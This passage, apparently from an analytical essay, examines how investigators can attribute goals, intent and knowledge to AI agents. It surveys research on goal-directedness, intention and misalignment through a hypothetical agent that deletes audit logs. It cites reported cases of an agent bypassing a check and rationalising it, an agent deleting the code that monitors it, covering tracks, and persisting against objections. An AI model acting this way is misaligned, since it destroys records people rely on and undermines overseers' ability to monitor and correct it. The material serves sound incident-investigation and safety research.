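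The calculation has three steps. The first is to find, for each level of success the system could achieve, the most random policy that reaches it. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond the goal and how well the system achieves it. The second is to choose the policy from this set that best predicts the system's actual decisions. The third is to subtract the accuracy of random guessing from that policy's accuracy.

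Suppose the audit-log agent repeatedly chooses between two folders and picks the one that would free more space 90% of the time. The best prediction gives that folder a probability of 0.9. Accuracy is measured by surprise, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to the agent's actual choice. The surprise is 0.15 bits when the agent picks that folder and 3.32 bits when it doesn't, so the average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. Random guessing between two options always has a surprise of 1 bit. The agent's score is the difference, about 0.53 bits per decision. An agent that picked that folder 80% of the time would score 0.28, and one that always picked it would score 1.

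Several properties of the score affect what an investigator can conclude from it:

- The score adds up over decisions. Ten choices like these would give 5.3 bits, so scores from tasks of different lengths aren't directly comparable.
- An agent that picked the wrong folder 90% of the time would also score 0.53, because its choices would be equally predictable from the goal. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such an agent a negative score instead.
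- A system scores zero for any goal that it can't affect.
- Success at an easy goal earns a low score. In a simulated world with a cliff, the researchers enlarged the area that counted as the destination, and the score for reaching it fell even though the policy was still optimal. Similarly, if almost any deletion would free enough space, freeing it is weak evidence that the agent was trying to.

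A high score for an outcome also doesn't establish that the outcome is a final goal rather than a means to one. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect an outcome only through some intermediate variable, the system scores at least as high for that variable as for the outcome. For example, if the agent can keep the server running only by freeing disk space, it will score at least as high for freeing disk space as for keeping the server running.

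The score depends heavily on the choice of variables. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score if its goal is defined as performing those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little. If investigators leave out the variable that the system is trying to affect, the score may be misleadingly low. They also need to be able to run different policies in the same environment, so logs of the incident are not enough.

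### What the thermostat shows

The thermostat is a useful test case because several definitions of agency include it, though few people would say it acted on its own in any interesting sense.

Orseau and colleagues place a thermostat "on the knife edge" because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour. Under MacDermott and colleagues' measure, a reliable thermostat would get the maximum score for keeping the room near the set temperature, because that goal predicts every decision. Orseau and colleagues' test is stricter here because it also compares the goal with simple rules, while MacDermott and colleagues' measure compares it only with random guessing.

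Kenton and colleagues exclude the thermostat by imagining that someone has modified the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat would still switch the heater on when the room was cold, making the room colder. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process does meet the definition. Miehling and colleagues also exclude the thermostat on its own, because it has no model of what its actions do.

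A language-model agent in charge of the same heater could read a note about the modification and leave the heater off. Neither a record of ordinary heating nor a high predictability score would reveal this difference between the two systems. An investigator who wants to claim more than that a system responded to its input should therefore look for evidence of how it behaves when the effects of its actions change.

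A system that passes the low threshold separating the deletions from a disk failure has not necessarily selected an action for its consequences. A headline saying that an agent "acted on its own" usually suggests that the agent did at least that.

### Stating the frame

The thermostat gets different verdicts partly because the definitions differ. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that even a single definition gives different verdicts depending on choices that the observer makes. The paper calls these choices a reference frame. It starts from four conditions for agency, based largely on Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, and argues that each depends on the frame.

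The first condition is a boundary between the system and its environment. Niels Bohr's example was a stick in a person's hand, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. For a language-model agent, the boundary could include only the weights, or also the scaffolding, the memory files and the program that samples each token. In the dropped-rule version, whether the agent lost the company's instruction or never received it depends on where the boundary is drawn.

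The system must also be the source of its actions, unlike a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it. Abel and colleagues point out that the results of causal tests for this depend on which variables the observer includes. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this and discuss a learning system in which a "critic" estimates how good each action would be and an "actor" uses those estimates to choose actions. A detailed model of this system contains two agents, and a coarser model contains one.

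The argument is strongest for the next condition, having a goal, because some goal fits any behaviour. An observer could attribute to a thermostat stuck at 20 degrees the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and to a rock the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A utility function that gives every outcome the same value is consistent with anything a system does. To exclude such goals, the observer needs a further principle, such as preferring simple goals or ones useful for prediction.

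Finally, the system must adapt its behaviour to its input. A fixed policy can give different outputs for different inputs. Whether that counts as adapting depends on the level of description, as Floridi and Sanders also argued.

Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to future work. Even if all four premises are true, some systems may get the same answer under every reasonable frame, because the premises about the source of action and about adaptation imply only that the answer varies for some systems. For example, no sensible choice of boundary or variables would make the failed disk an agent that was trying to destroy the logs.

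Even when the verdict depends on the frame, it can be true or false once someone has specified the frame. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, and both are measurable. Physicists can convert one speed into the other, but Abel and colleagues offer no such rule for agency and leave open how to choose a frame. The purpose of an investigation often helps with that choice. A company deciding whether to replace its scaffolding needs a boundary that separates the scaffolding from the model, but a customer who wants to know whether the whole product is safe doesn't need that boundary.

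Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and conclude that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. One of their reasons is that the same behavior can fit narrower or broader goals. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese or simply to stop being hungry. Likewise, the audit-log agent might be after free space, exactly forty gigabytes or an end to the disk warnings. They also show that the calculations quickly become intractable when several agents respond to one another, as happens in many real incidents.

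Looking inside the model doesn't by itself solve the problem of specifying a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that researchers who train classifiers to detect goal-directedness from a model's internal activity still have to distinguish one goal from a slightly more specific one. Some newer work, such as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), combines internal and external evidence.

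These arguments count against any claim to have found a system's one true goal, but less against a comparison between two specified goals. An investigator can test whether the agent would stop at forty gigabytes, or whether it would turn off the warnings if it could. Each test rules out some descriptions of the agent's goal, and the remaining ones would often all lead to the same fix.

The results of these tests depend on the frame, which is what investigators count as part of the system, which variables they measure, which goals they compare and what they count as adaptation. Investigators can still use the tests to attribute an action to an AI agent, but they should state the frame before running them. Otherwise, a developer could choose the system's boundary after a failure to shift the blame, for example by attributing a scaffolding failure to the model or a model failure to the user's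 settings. Investigators should also report whether the result changes under another reasonable frame.

### How fully models pursue a given goal

An agent can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as follows:

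goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random towers average 15 cm, the model's towers average 16.8 cm, and a model that made full use of the same abilities would average 17.4 cm. The model beats random building by 1.8 cm out of a possible 2.4 cm, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. A model that measures blocks badly could still score 1 if it did as well as its measuring ability allowed.

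To estimate how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities, the researchers tested each ability separately and then simulated the combined task. They used a text-based world with three to five blocks, where models could measure a block's height any number of times but each measurement was noisy. The four main tasks required models to gather information, think through possible arrangements, carry out a plan despite disruptions, or do all three. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task for each number of blocks.

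Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they appeared to fall slightly short when they had to gather information. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, but took only one and built a poor pair of towers.

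The models' ranking was roughly the same across the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but encouragement didn't bring it close to full use of its abilities.

In these results, an unused ability is weak evidence of a hidden aim, because models often left abilities unused in simple tasks where they had no apparent reason to do badly. So in the stray-command case, even if the agent could have checked its wildcard, its failure to do so is weak evidence that it chose not to and accepted the loss of the logs.

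The study tested models only on goals that the researchers gave them in the prompt. As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, a model that took few measurements might have been following another tendency from its training, such as keeping its output short. Their method also assumes that small tasks demand less goal-directedness than large ones. Developers have since released much more capable models, so the scores are weak evidence of how fully today's agents pursue their tasks.

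### Consistent and inconsistent failures

If an agent deletes the logs once, an investigator may want to know whether it would do so again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use repeated runs to ask whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the correct result, and variance is how much its behaviour differs from run to run. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a score of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction.

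In the audit log example, a deletion counts as 1 and no deletion, the correct result, counts as 0. An agent that deletes the logs in every run has a bias of 1 and a variance of 0, so its incoherence is 0. An agent that deletes them in one run out of ten has an average of 0.1, a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09. Its total error is 0.1, so its incoherence is 0.09/0.1, or 0.9.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software problems from GitHub and questions about safety-related behaviour. Variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned longer or took more actions. This was also true of longer attempts compared with shorter ones at the same science question or coding task, even though both did about equally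 well.

Model size had no consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but equally or less coherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so the models improved faster at pursuing the right target than at reaching it reliably.

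Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal the AI was not trained to have. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry. They still consider badly chosen training goals a serious problem, and think their results make research on reward hacking relatively more important.

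Critics objected mainly to drawing this conclusion from the measurements. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, argues that the technical meaning of "incoherence" differs misleadingly from the ordinary one, and that the experiments don't support predictions about future alignment. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that an explanation unrelated to the models also fits the results. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the basic finding but says that the measure combines failures with different causes and fixes.

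The audit-log calculation supports the first of these objections. For a single yes-or-no outcome, incoherence is 1 minus the failure rate, so an agent that carefully covered its tracks in one run out of ten would score 0.9, even if its reasoning in that run was perfectly coherent. The study's coding measure works the same way, with one yes-or-no outcome for each test of the code. The finding about longer attempts isn't only a result of this arithmetic, since the longer and shorter attempts had similar task scores. But a high incoherence score doesn't rule out a goal that the agent pursues only occasionally.

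Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, argued that simple measurements are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments. One critic had imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asked whether its "incoherence" should reassure anyone. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would be a much better position to be in. That seems right, but only because the bias is so small. The incoherence score is a ratio and doesn't measure the size of the bias, so a model can have a high score and still have a large bias.

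Consistent failure isn't proof of a goal either. In the stray-command version, the agent has a trained habit of writing careless commands, so it might delete the logs in almost every replay without aiming to. Hägele and colleagues also needed tasks with a known correct result, which they say limits what their method can show about hidden objectives. Repeated runs are most useful for estimating how often a failure would recur. To find out what the agent was aiming at, an investigator also has to change what the deletion would achieve and see whether the agent still deletes the logs.

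## Intention: what the system aimed at and what it merely caused

Deleting the audit logs frees disk space, adds a line to the command history and leaves the company without its record. The agent causes all three effects, but it may have aimed at only one. The others are then side effects, even if the agent could foresee them.

### Reasons and plans

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe held that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. She imagined a man working a pump that sends poisoned water to a house. If someone asks why he is moving his arm, he can answer that he is working the pump to fill the house's tank, and filling the tank to poison the people inside. His moving arm may also cast a shadow on a rock. If someone asks why he is casting the shadow and he replies that he hadn't noticed it, he isn't casting it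 intentionally.

In the shortcut version of the audit-log story, the answers would lead from the delete command to the empty folder, and then to the free space the administrator wanted. They would not include the company's loss of its record.

Anscombe's question is more useful as a definition of intention than as a way to investigate software. People usually know what they are doing and why without inferring it, but a model's answer after the event is weak evidence of what it intended, as with the PocketOS agent's explanation of the deletion it carried out.

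Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats intentions as parts of plans. An intention settles one question and shapes later ones. Someone who has decided to fly to Boston on Tuesday, for example, stops asking whether to go, starts working out how to get to the airport, and turns down lunch in Chicago that day.

Bratman distinguished intending a result from foreseeing it. One bomber pilot attacks a weapons factory, knowing the blast will kill children in the school next door. Another drops bombs to kill the children and terrorise the enemy. If the school might be evacuated, only the second pilot has to adjust his plan. Similarly, suppose an AI agent is deleting audit logs and an employee starts copying them to a second server. An agent that is trying to destroy evidence has to deal with the copy, but one that is only trying to free disk space can ignore it.

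The agent in the UK AI Security Institute's test behaved as if it had a plan of this kind. When someone challenged its code, it changed its methods and kept trying to get the code accepted. This is good evidence that it intended to get the code accepted, but not that it wanted to harm the people who would use the project.

A language-model agent mostly keeps its plans in its context or in files it can reread, such as a to-do list, so it can lose a plan the same way it can lose an instruction. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, suggests that a system with a fixed policy is arguably already committed to what that policy would make it do. This seems to count too much as commitment. Fixed weights can dispose an agent to delete logs whenever a disk fills up, but until a disk does fill up, the agent hasn't settled on deleting them or started looking for a way to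 do it.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, proposed a way to calculate whether an agent acted for the sake of an outcome. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) refined it in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. In their example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them. More generally, an agent acted for the sake of an outcome if some other action would have been at least as good for the agent had the outcome been guaranteed.

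Let *a* be the action the agent took, *a′* an alternative, and *O* a set of outcomes. The agent intended the outcomes in *O* if:

1. EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a′*, with *O* fixed as *a* would have left it), and
2. no smaller set taken from *O* meets the first condition.

EU stands for expected utility, the average value of the results to the agent across the possibilities it considers, weighted by the probability it assigns to each.

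Suppose the audit-log agent assigns a value of 10 to freed space, −1 to carrying out the deletion, and 0 to the company's loss of its record. Deleting the logs is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and doing nothing is worth 0, so the agent deletes them.

Now suppose someone guarantees the space by installing a larger disk. Doing nothing is then worth 10 and deleting is worth 9, so the agent would no longer delete the records, which means it intended to free space. Suppose instead that the loss is guaranteed because the records are about to become permanently unreadable, although the damaged files will still take up forty gigabytes. Doing nothing is then worth 0 and deleting is still worth 9, so the agent would still delete them, which means the loss was a side effect.

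If the agent also wants the evidence gone and values that at 10, deleting is worth 10 + 10 − 1 = 19. If only the space or only the loss is guaranteed, doing nothing is worth 10, so the agent would still delete. Testing the outcomes one at a time would therefore imply that it intended neither. But if both are guaranteed, doing nothing is worth 20 and the agent would not delete, so it intended both. The definitions use sets of outcomes to cover such cases.

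| Outcome guaranteed | If the loss is worth 0: deleting / doing nothing | If the loss is worth 10: deleting / doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 / 0 | 19 / 0 |
| Free space | 9 / 10 | 19 / 10 |
| Loss of the record | 9 / 0 | 19 / 10 |
| Both | 9 / 10 | 19 / 20 |

The second condition excludes side effects from the set. When the agent cares only about space, guaranteeing both outcomes also makes doing nothing better, but guaranteeing the space alone would be enough to make it better.

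### Choices that change the verdict

The calculation treats the company's loss as a side effect, but the agent in the shortcut version deleted the logs on purpose to free space. Both can be true if removing the files from the disk and losing the record are separate outcomes. The agent intended to remove the files, because if they were going to disappear from the disk anyway, the space would become free and it would have no reason to act. It did not intend the company to lose its record, because a second copy elsewhere would have prevented that loss and still let the agent free the space.

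An investigator who used a single variable, "the logs are gone", would get a different answer, because the loss would then be what freed the space. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show the same thing with a version of the trolley problem in which someone diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it. If being hit and dying are separate variables, that person intended to hit the man but not to kill him, whereas if they are one variable, the person intended the death. They suggest that one variable is appropriate for someone who cannot imagine the man being hit without dying.

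Without a limit like this, people could excuse almost any harm by describing it finely enough. So in the audit-log case, an investigator should look for signs that the agent distinguished removing the files from destroying the record, such as a search for a backup.

The verdict also depends on which alternatives the investigator considers. Suppose the agent could have freed the same space by clearing out temporary files, at a cost of 3 because that takes more commands. Compared with doing nothing, it deleted the logs to free space. Compared with clearing the temporary files, which would also have freed the space, it chose the logs to save effort. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave the choice of alternatives to whoever builds the model and accept that people may disagree about it.

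Ward and colleagues revised the earlier definition because it allows an agent to intend something it can't influence. In their example, a recommendation system scores a point whenever a user keeps watching. Some users fall asleep with the app running, which is the best possible result for the system, so under the earlier definition the system intends for them to fall asleep. Their version also specifies the circumstances in which the agent intended the outcome. They prove that under this version, an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision causes that outcome according to its own picture of the world.

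An agent can want an outcome and cause it without intending to cause it that way. In a well-known philosophical example, a man on his way to murder his uncle is so nervous that he loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead but didn't intend to kill him by running over that pedestrian. Similarly, even if the agent in the stray-command version had wanted the logs gone, it would not have intended to destroy them with a wildcard that it didn't know would match them.

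### Testing the definition on AI systems

There is no direct way to measure how much a language model values free disk space, so Ward and colleagues give a second definition that uses only behaviour. Under this definition, a system intended an outcome if it would have acted differently had that outcome been guaranteed. They prove that the two definitions agree if the system always does what is best for it, however its circumstances change, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. They argue that GPT-4 roughly meets these conditions, but say it is unclear how far language models in general do.

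They first apply the definition to other researchers' experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of this agent, it ignored the coin and kept going to the end, so it hadn't intended to get the coin. Another agent had trained with the coin in many different places. When the coin was directly in front of it, it no longer headed for the end of the level, so it had intended to get the coin.

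They then held short conversations with GPT-4:

- A user who might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that it had intended to get the user medical help.
- The researchers told GPT-4 to get the user to say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already said "banana", but not if the user had said "apple".
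- In another version, the researchers told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It first tried to get the user to say "monkey", then moved on to "banana" once that had worked. Getting the user to say "monkey" was therefore an intended means.
- GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", it refused. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

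Ward and colleagues offer two explanations for the last result. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, in which case it never intended to teach anyone to make the explosive. Or it may have understood all along, and the mention of C-4 may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful.

The problem is that the added sentence both guaranteed the outcome and revealed the topic of the text to GPT-4. A control conversation could have separated these effects by mentioning C-4 without saying that the user already knew how to make it. The "apple" conversation served as this kind of control in the banana test.

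A test of the audit-log agent would need a control too. Telling the agent that the logs are already unreadable also tells it that somebody has looked at them, so some copies of the agent should be told only that somebody has looked. Each copy should repeat the task many times. Ward and colleagues' conversations demonstrate a method but are too few to show how often GPT-4 had these intentions.

### The criminal law's ladder

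Courts have long needed more than two categories for states of mind. Killing someone on purpose is murder, while killing through recklessness is typically manslaughter. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have adapted, distinguishes purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The table applies the Code's tests to the audit logs.

| Level | Test for a harmful result | Example |
|---|---|---|
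| Purpose | The actor's conscious object is to cause it | The agent deletes the logs to destroy evidence |
| Knowledge | The actor is aware that it is practically certain | The agent wants space, has read that no other copy exists, and deletes the logs |
| Recklessness | The actor consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it | The agent notes that there may be no backup and deletes the logs without checking |
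| Negligence | The actor should have been aware of the risk but wasn't | The agent never considers what its wildcard might match |

Some lawyers would reject testing an AI system for intent. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) holds that AI "doesn't 'intend' anything" because it isn't sentient. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) asks what a model's mental state could be. If words such as "conscious" are taken literally, no one can say whether any AI system meets the first three tests. Ashton instead assumes that intent doesn't require a human brain and looks for functional equivalents. The system must be able to choose between actions, predict their results using its own model of the world, and prefer some results to others.

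Like the formal definitions, the law treats the means to an end as intended. In an English case from 1960, a man bribed a mayor to try to expose corruption, and the court found that he had still intended to corrupt a public official. A result can also be intended even if it is unlikely. An assassin who shoots from very far away, expecting to miss, still intends to hit the target. Likewise, an agent that tries a password with little chance of success still intends to get in.

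The formal definitions differ most from the law in how they treat side effects. Suppose someone puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance, knowing that the people on board will die. The formal definitions treat their deaths as a side effect, because the bomber would have planted the bomb even if they were certain to survive, or certain to die anyway. English courts can treat such deaths as intended if they were virtually certain and the bomber realised this. Lawyers call this oblique intent. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) adds oblique intent to two formal accounts that otherwise don't count the deaths as intended.

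Ashton expects algorithms to cause harm more often as a side effect than as an aim, which makes this level especially relevant to AI. It should also be easier to prove, because a court would not need to identify exactly what the system was aiming at. In the audit-log case, evidence that the agent had registered that no other copy existed would be enough to prove knowledge, even if its motive remained unclear.

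Ashton's definition of direct intent is too broad. It counts a foreseeable result as intended if the system aimed at it, or if the system had an alternative that it could see was less likely to cause the result. Ashton means the second clause to reflect how courts infer a person's aim from their choices. But almost every risky action has a safer alternative. A driver can foresee that any trip might end in a crash, and that staying at home would make one less likely, but doesn't intend to crash. Under this clause, the first three rows of the table would all be cases of direct intent. It would be better to treat the choice of a riskier action as a reason to suspect that the system aimed at the result, and not as enough to make the result intended.

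Whether an actor was reckless depends on what it knew and on an outside standard for which risks are acceptable. A 0.5% chance of losing a temporary file may be acceptable even when the same chance of losing the only audit record isn't. Ashton points out that small chances also add up when automation repeats a task many times. If each clean-up job has an independent 0.5% chance of destroying something irreplaceable, the chance of at least one loss in 1,000 jobs is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. A single run might then carry a small risk while the company that schedules all the jobs is almost certain to suffer a loss. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) applies the same scale to companies, and counts it as reckless to run an AI system despite clear evidence that it is unreliable.

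Negligence doesn't depend on what the actor was aware of, but it requires a standard of comparison. For an agent, this could be a reasonable person or a reasonable algorithm. Ashton notes that people are much better at judging what other people ought to know than what an algorithm ought to know. A competent administrator would check a wildcard before running a delete command. If most agents of the same generation would too, both standards lead to the same verdict, but if they wouldn't, the verdict depends on which standard is used.

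### Misalignment or mistake

AI researchers often use a simpler division that depends mainly on what the system knew. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's strategy for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, describe four areas of risk:

- **Misuse:** a user intentionally gets the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
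- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing that its output would have harmful consequences the developer didn't intend.
- **Structural risks:** harm comes from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems, and no single one of them is at fault.

They do not present these areas as a complete classification, and one incident can belong to several. If an agent gets help from a criminal to steal its own weights, that is both misalignment and misuse.

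*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, bases the choice of fix on whether the model was misaligned or made a mistake. If a model deleted the code that monitors it, a filter on destructive commands should be enough for a model that was confused, but not for one that was trying to escape monitoring. Anthropic similarly asks whether a model that helped with a harmful request failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and helped anyway.

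But the post replaces the developer's intent with the user's, which can change whether an incident counts as misalignment. In the dropped-rule version, the agent didn't know it was breaking a rule. Suppose instead that the company's rule had stayed in the agent's context, and the agent had registered it but deleted the logs anyway because of its training. It would have knowingly gone against what its user wanted while doing what its developer trained it to do. This would be misalignment by the post's definition but not by Shah and colleagues'. An incident report should therefore specify whose intent the agent violated.

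### What counts as knowing

Shah and colleagues use "know" very broadly. Under their more precise definition, a system is misaligned if it produces harmful output for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training. It counts even if the model can't put it into words, as long as researchers could detect it with a probe, a small program trained to read information from a model's internal activity. An extrinsic reason lies in the outside world. If a model jokes about death to a user who is at a funeral, and nobody has told it about the funeral, the model has made a mistake but is not misaligned under this definition.

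Under the broad definition, a system can be misaligned without knowing what it is doing. Shah and colleagues count a loan system with a statistical bias against a minority as misaligned, although nothing in their example requires the system to be aware of the bias. In the case of the stray command, the agent made a mistake, because it didn't know, in the ordinary sense, that it was deleting the logs. But it was careless because its training had rewarded speed, which is an intrinsic reason that its developer wouldn't endorse, so the broad definition makes the incident at least partly misalignment. This classification makes sense for finding faults that retraining could fix, but it misleads readers who take "misaligned" to mean that the agent knew what it was doing.

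**Wilful blindness.** Suppose the agent suspects that the audit folder contains the only copy of the logs. It could check by opening a file called "backups", but it doesn't, because the answer might prevent it from finishing the job. In the ordinary sense, it doesn't know that there is no backup. Courts developed the doctrine of wilful blindness for people who do this, and in some circumstances they treat deliberately avoiding a fact as equivalent to knowing it. According to a ruling quoted in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, the doctrine requires more than recklessness or negligence.

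The broad definition handles this case well, because a tendency to avoid inconvenient facts is an intrinsic reason. The evidence is harder to get, because an agent may leave a file unopened merely to save a step. Everitt and colleagues found that models often gathered too little information even in simple block-stacking tasks. An investigator could replay the job several times, changing how important the file's contents are but keeping their length the same. If the agent reads the file when the contents can't affect the deletion and skips it when they might, it is probably avoiding the information, not just saving effort.

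An AI system might form self-serving beliefs. Shah and colleagues imagine a stock-trading system whose training rewards it for making money and penalises it when it is caught trading on inside information. This could select for a system that "honestly believes" its trades are legitimate, perhaps because it forgets the fraudulent step. Ashton similarly warns that an algorithm might learn a picture of the world that suits its objectives. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives a milder example, in which the model Kimi K2 Thinking bypassed a check instead of fixing the errors behind it, then produced rationalisations like "My approach is more proper than the user's".

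Shah and colleagues classify the trading system as misaligned because its training rewarded undetected fraud. The ordinary test would treat the fraud as a mistake if the system sincerely believed it was allowed. Their classification is more useful to a developer, because telling the system the rules wouldn't help much if it had learned to explain them away. Anthropic reported both recklessness and biased reasoning in its own models' incidents in 2026, which the section on investigation covers.

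An investigator can test for a double standard by giving some copies of the audit-log agent moderately good evidence that a backup exists, and other copies equally good evidence that it doesn't. If the agent accepts the first kind at once but keeps questioning the second, its belief depends partly on what it needs to be true. If it treats both alike and reaches the wrong conclusion, a mistake is the more likely explanation.

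A system can represent a rule without using it. Suppose a probe finds that, as the agent wrote the delete command, its internal activity contained the information that audit logs must not be deleted. This alone doesn't show that the agent was misaligned under the broad definition, which concerns the reasons for which the system acted. According to the Alignment Forum post, one circuit in a model might drive a behaviour while another represents a negative judgement of it.

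A person can also know a rule and fail to think of it at the right moment. If an employee learns a rule in training and forgets it late at night, most people would call the employee careless, but would not say the employee knowingly broke the rule. The same can apply to a capable language model, which will usually say, if asked, that deleting the only copy of an audit log is wrong. If having this information somewhere in its weights were enough for knowledge, a capable model would almost never break an ordinary rule by mistake.

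To find out whether the agent used the information, researchers would have to change the agent's internal representation of it and see whether the agent's behavior changes, as they did with the model that had learned to represent an Othello board. If strengthening the representation of the rule makes the agent stop and ask, the representation can influence the agent but was too weak on this occasion. If removing the representation also makes the agent stop hiding what it did, the agent was using the rule to work out what to conceal, which is strong evidence that it knew it was breaking the rule. If neither change makes any difference, the agent apparently wasn't using the information the probe found, so the finding is not good evidence of a knowing violation.

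Such experiments are not always possible, and their results can be inconclusive. *Model Incrimination* concluded that Kimi K2 Thinking took shortcuts because of a real tendency to avoid effort. But the case that the model didn't believe it was going against its users' wishes rests on a lack of evidence that it did. An investigator can then report that the agent took the shortcut on purpose, while leaving open whether it knew that the user would object.

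## Whether a trained goal can be the system's own

An agent can do something on purpose and still be serving someone else's goal. In the shortcut version of the audit-log story, the agent meant to delete the files, but only because the administrator wanted disk space. When people say that an agent acted of its own will, they usually mean that the goal was the agent's too. A model gets its goals from its training and from the text in its context, so it isn't obvious what would make a goal its own.

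### Acts of will

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) rejected the old view that an action is voluntary if a particular mental act, a volition, caused it. If that view were right, researchers might hope to find a volition in a model's internal activity just before the delete command. Ryle argued that even people don't have volitions. Suppose a volition makes someone pull a trigger. If he couldn't help having the volition, it would be absurd to call the pull voluntary. If the volition was itself voluntary, an earlier volition must have caused it, and so on without end. A defender could say that volitions are neither voluntary nor involuntary. Ryle replied that they would then seem to be neither virtuous nor wicked, which would be a problem for the moralists who relied on them.

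Ryle also pointed out that people decide whether an action was voluntary without looking for volitions. If a boy ties a granny knot instead of a reef knot, his teacher can find out whether he had learned to tie reef knots and whether something, such as numb fingers, got in his way. If he knew how and nothing stopped him, the mistake was his fault. We can ask similar questions about the stray command. Logs of earlier jobs could show that the agent usually checks its wildcards, and the log of this job could show that nothing prevented a check.

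Ryle describes strength of will as a tendency to stick to tasks despite obstacles and distractions. By that standard, the agent in the UK AI Security Institute's test had a strong will, because it kept trying to get its code accepted after people objected. But the Institute gave the agent its task, so this kind of persistence doesn't show that an aim was the agent's own.

### Agents that wake on a schedule

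Neuroscientists who study voluntary action also try to describe it without assuming a hidden act of will. *The Neurocognitive Bases of Human Volition* (Haggard, 2019) lists features that voluntary actions tend to have. They have no immediate external trigger, they aren't habitual, they serve a goal or a reason, they can be spontaneous, and the person is aware of starting them. No single feature seems necessary, but several together may be enough to make an action voluntary. Researchers still disagree about whether consciousness is strictly necessary.

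Haggard argues that voluntary actions seem to lack an external trigger because they draw on so much information, over such a long time, that it is hard to identify one stimulus that caused them. Voting seems voluntary, for example, yet it depends on many things outside the voter, such as the candidates' records and the parties' manifestos. Doubling up from a sudden pain in the abdomen doesn't seem voluntary, even though the trigger is inside the body. Haggard's explanation partly answers a complaint in *From Freedom From to Freedom To* that accounts of voluntary action as "internally generated" specify only what it is not.

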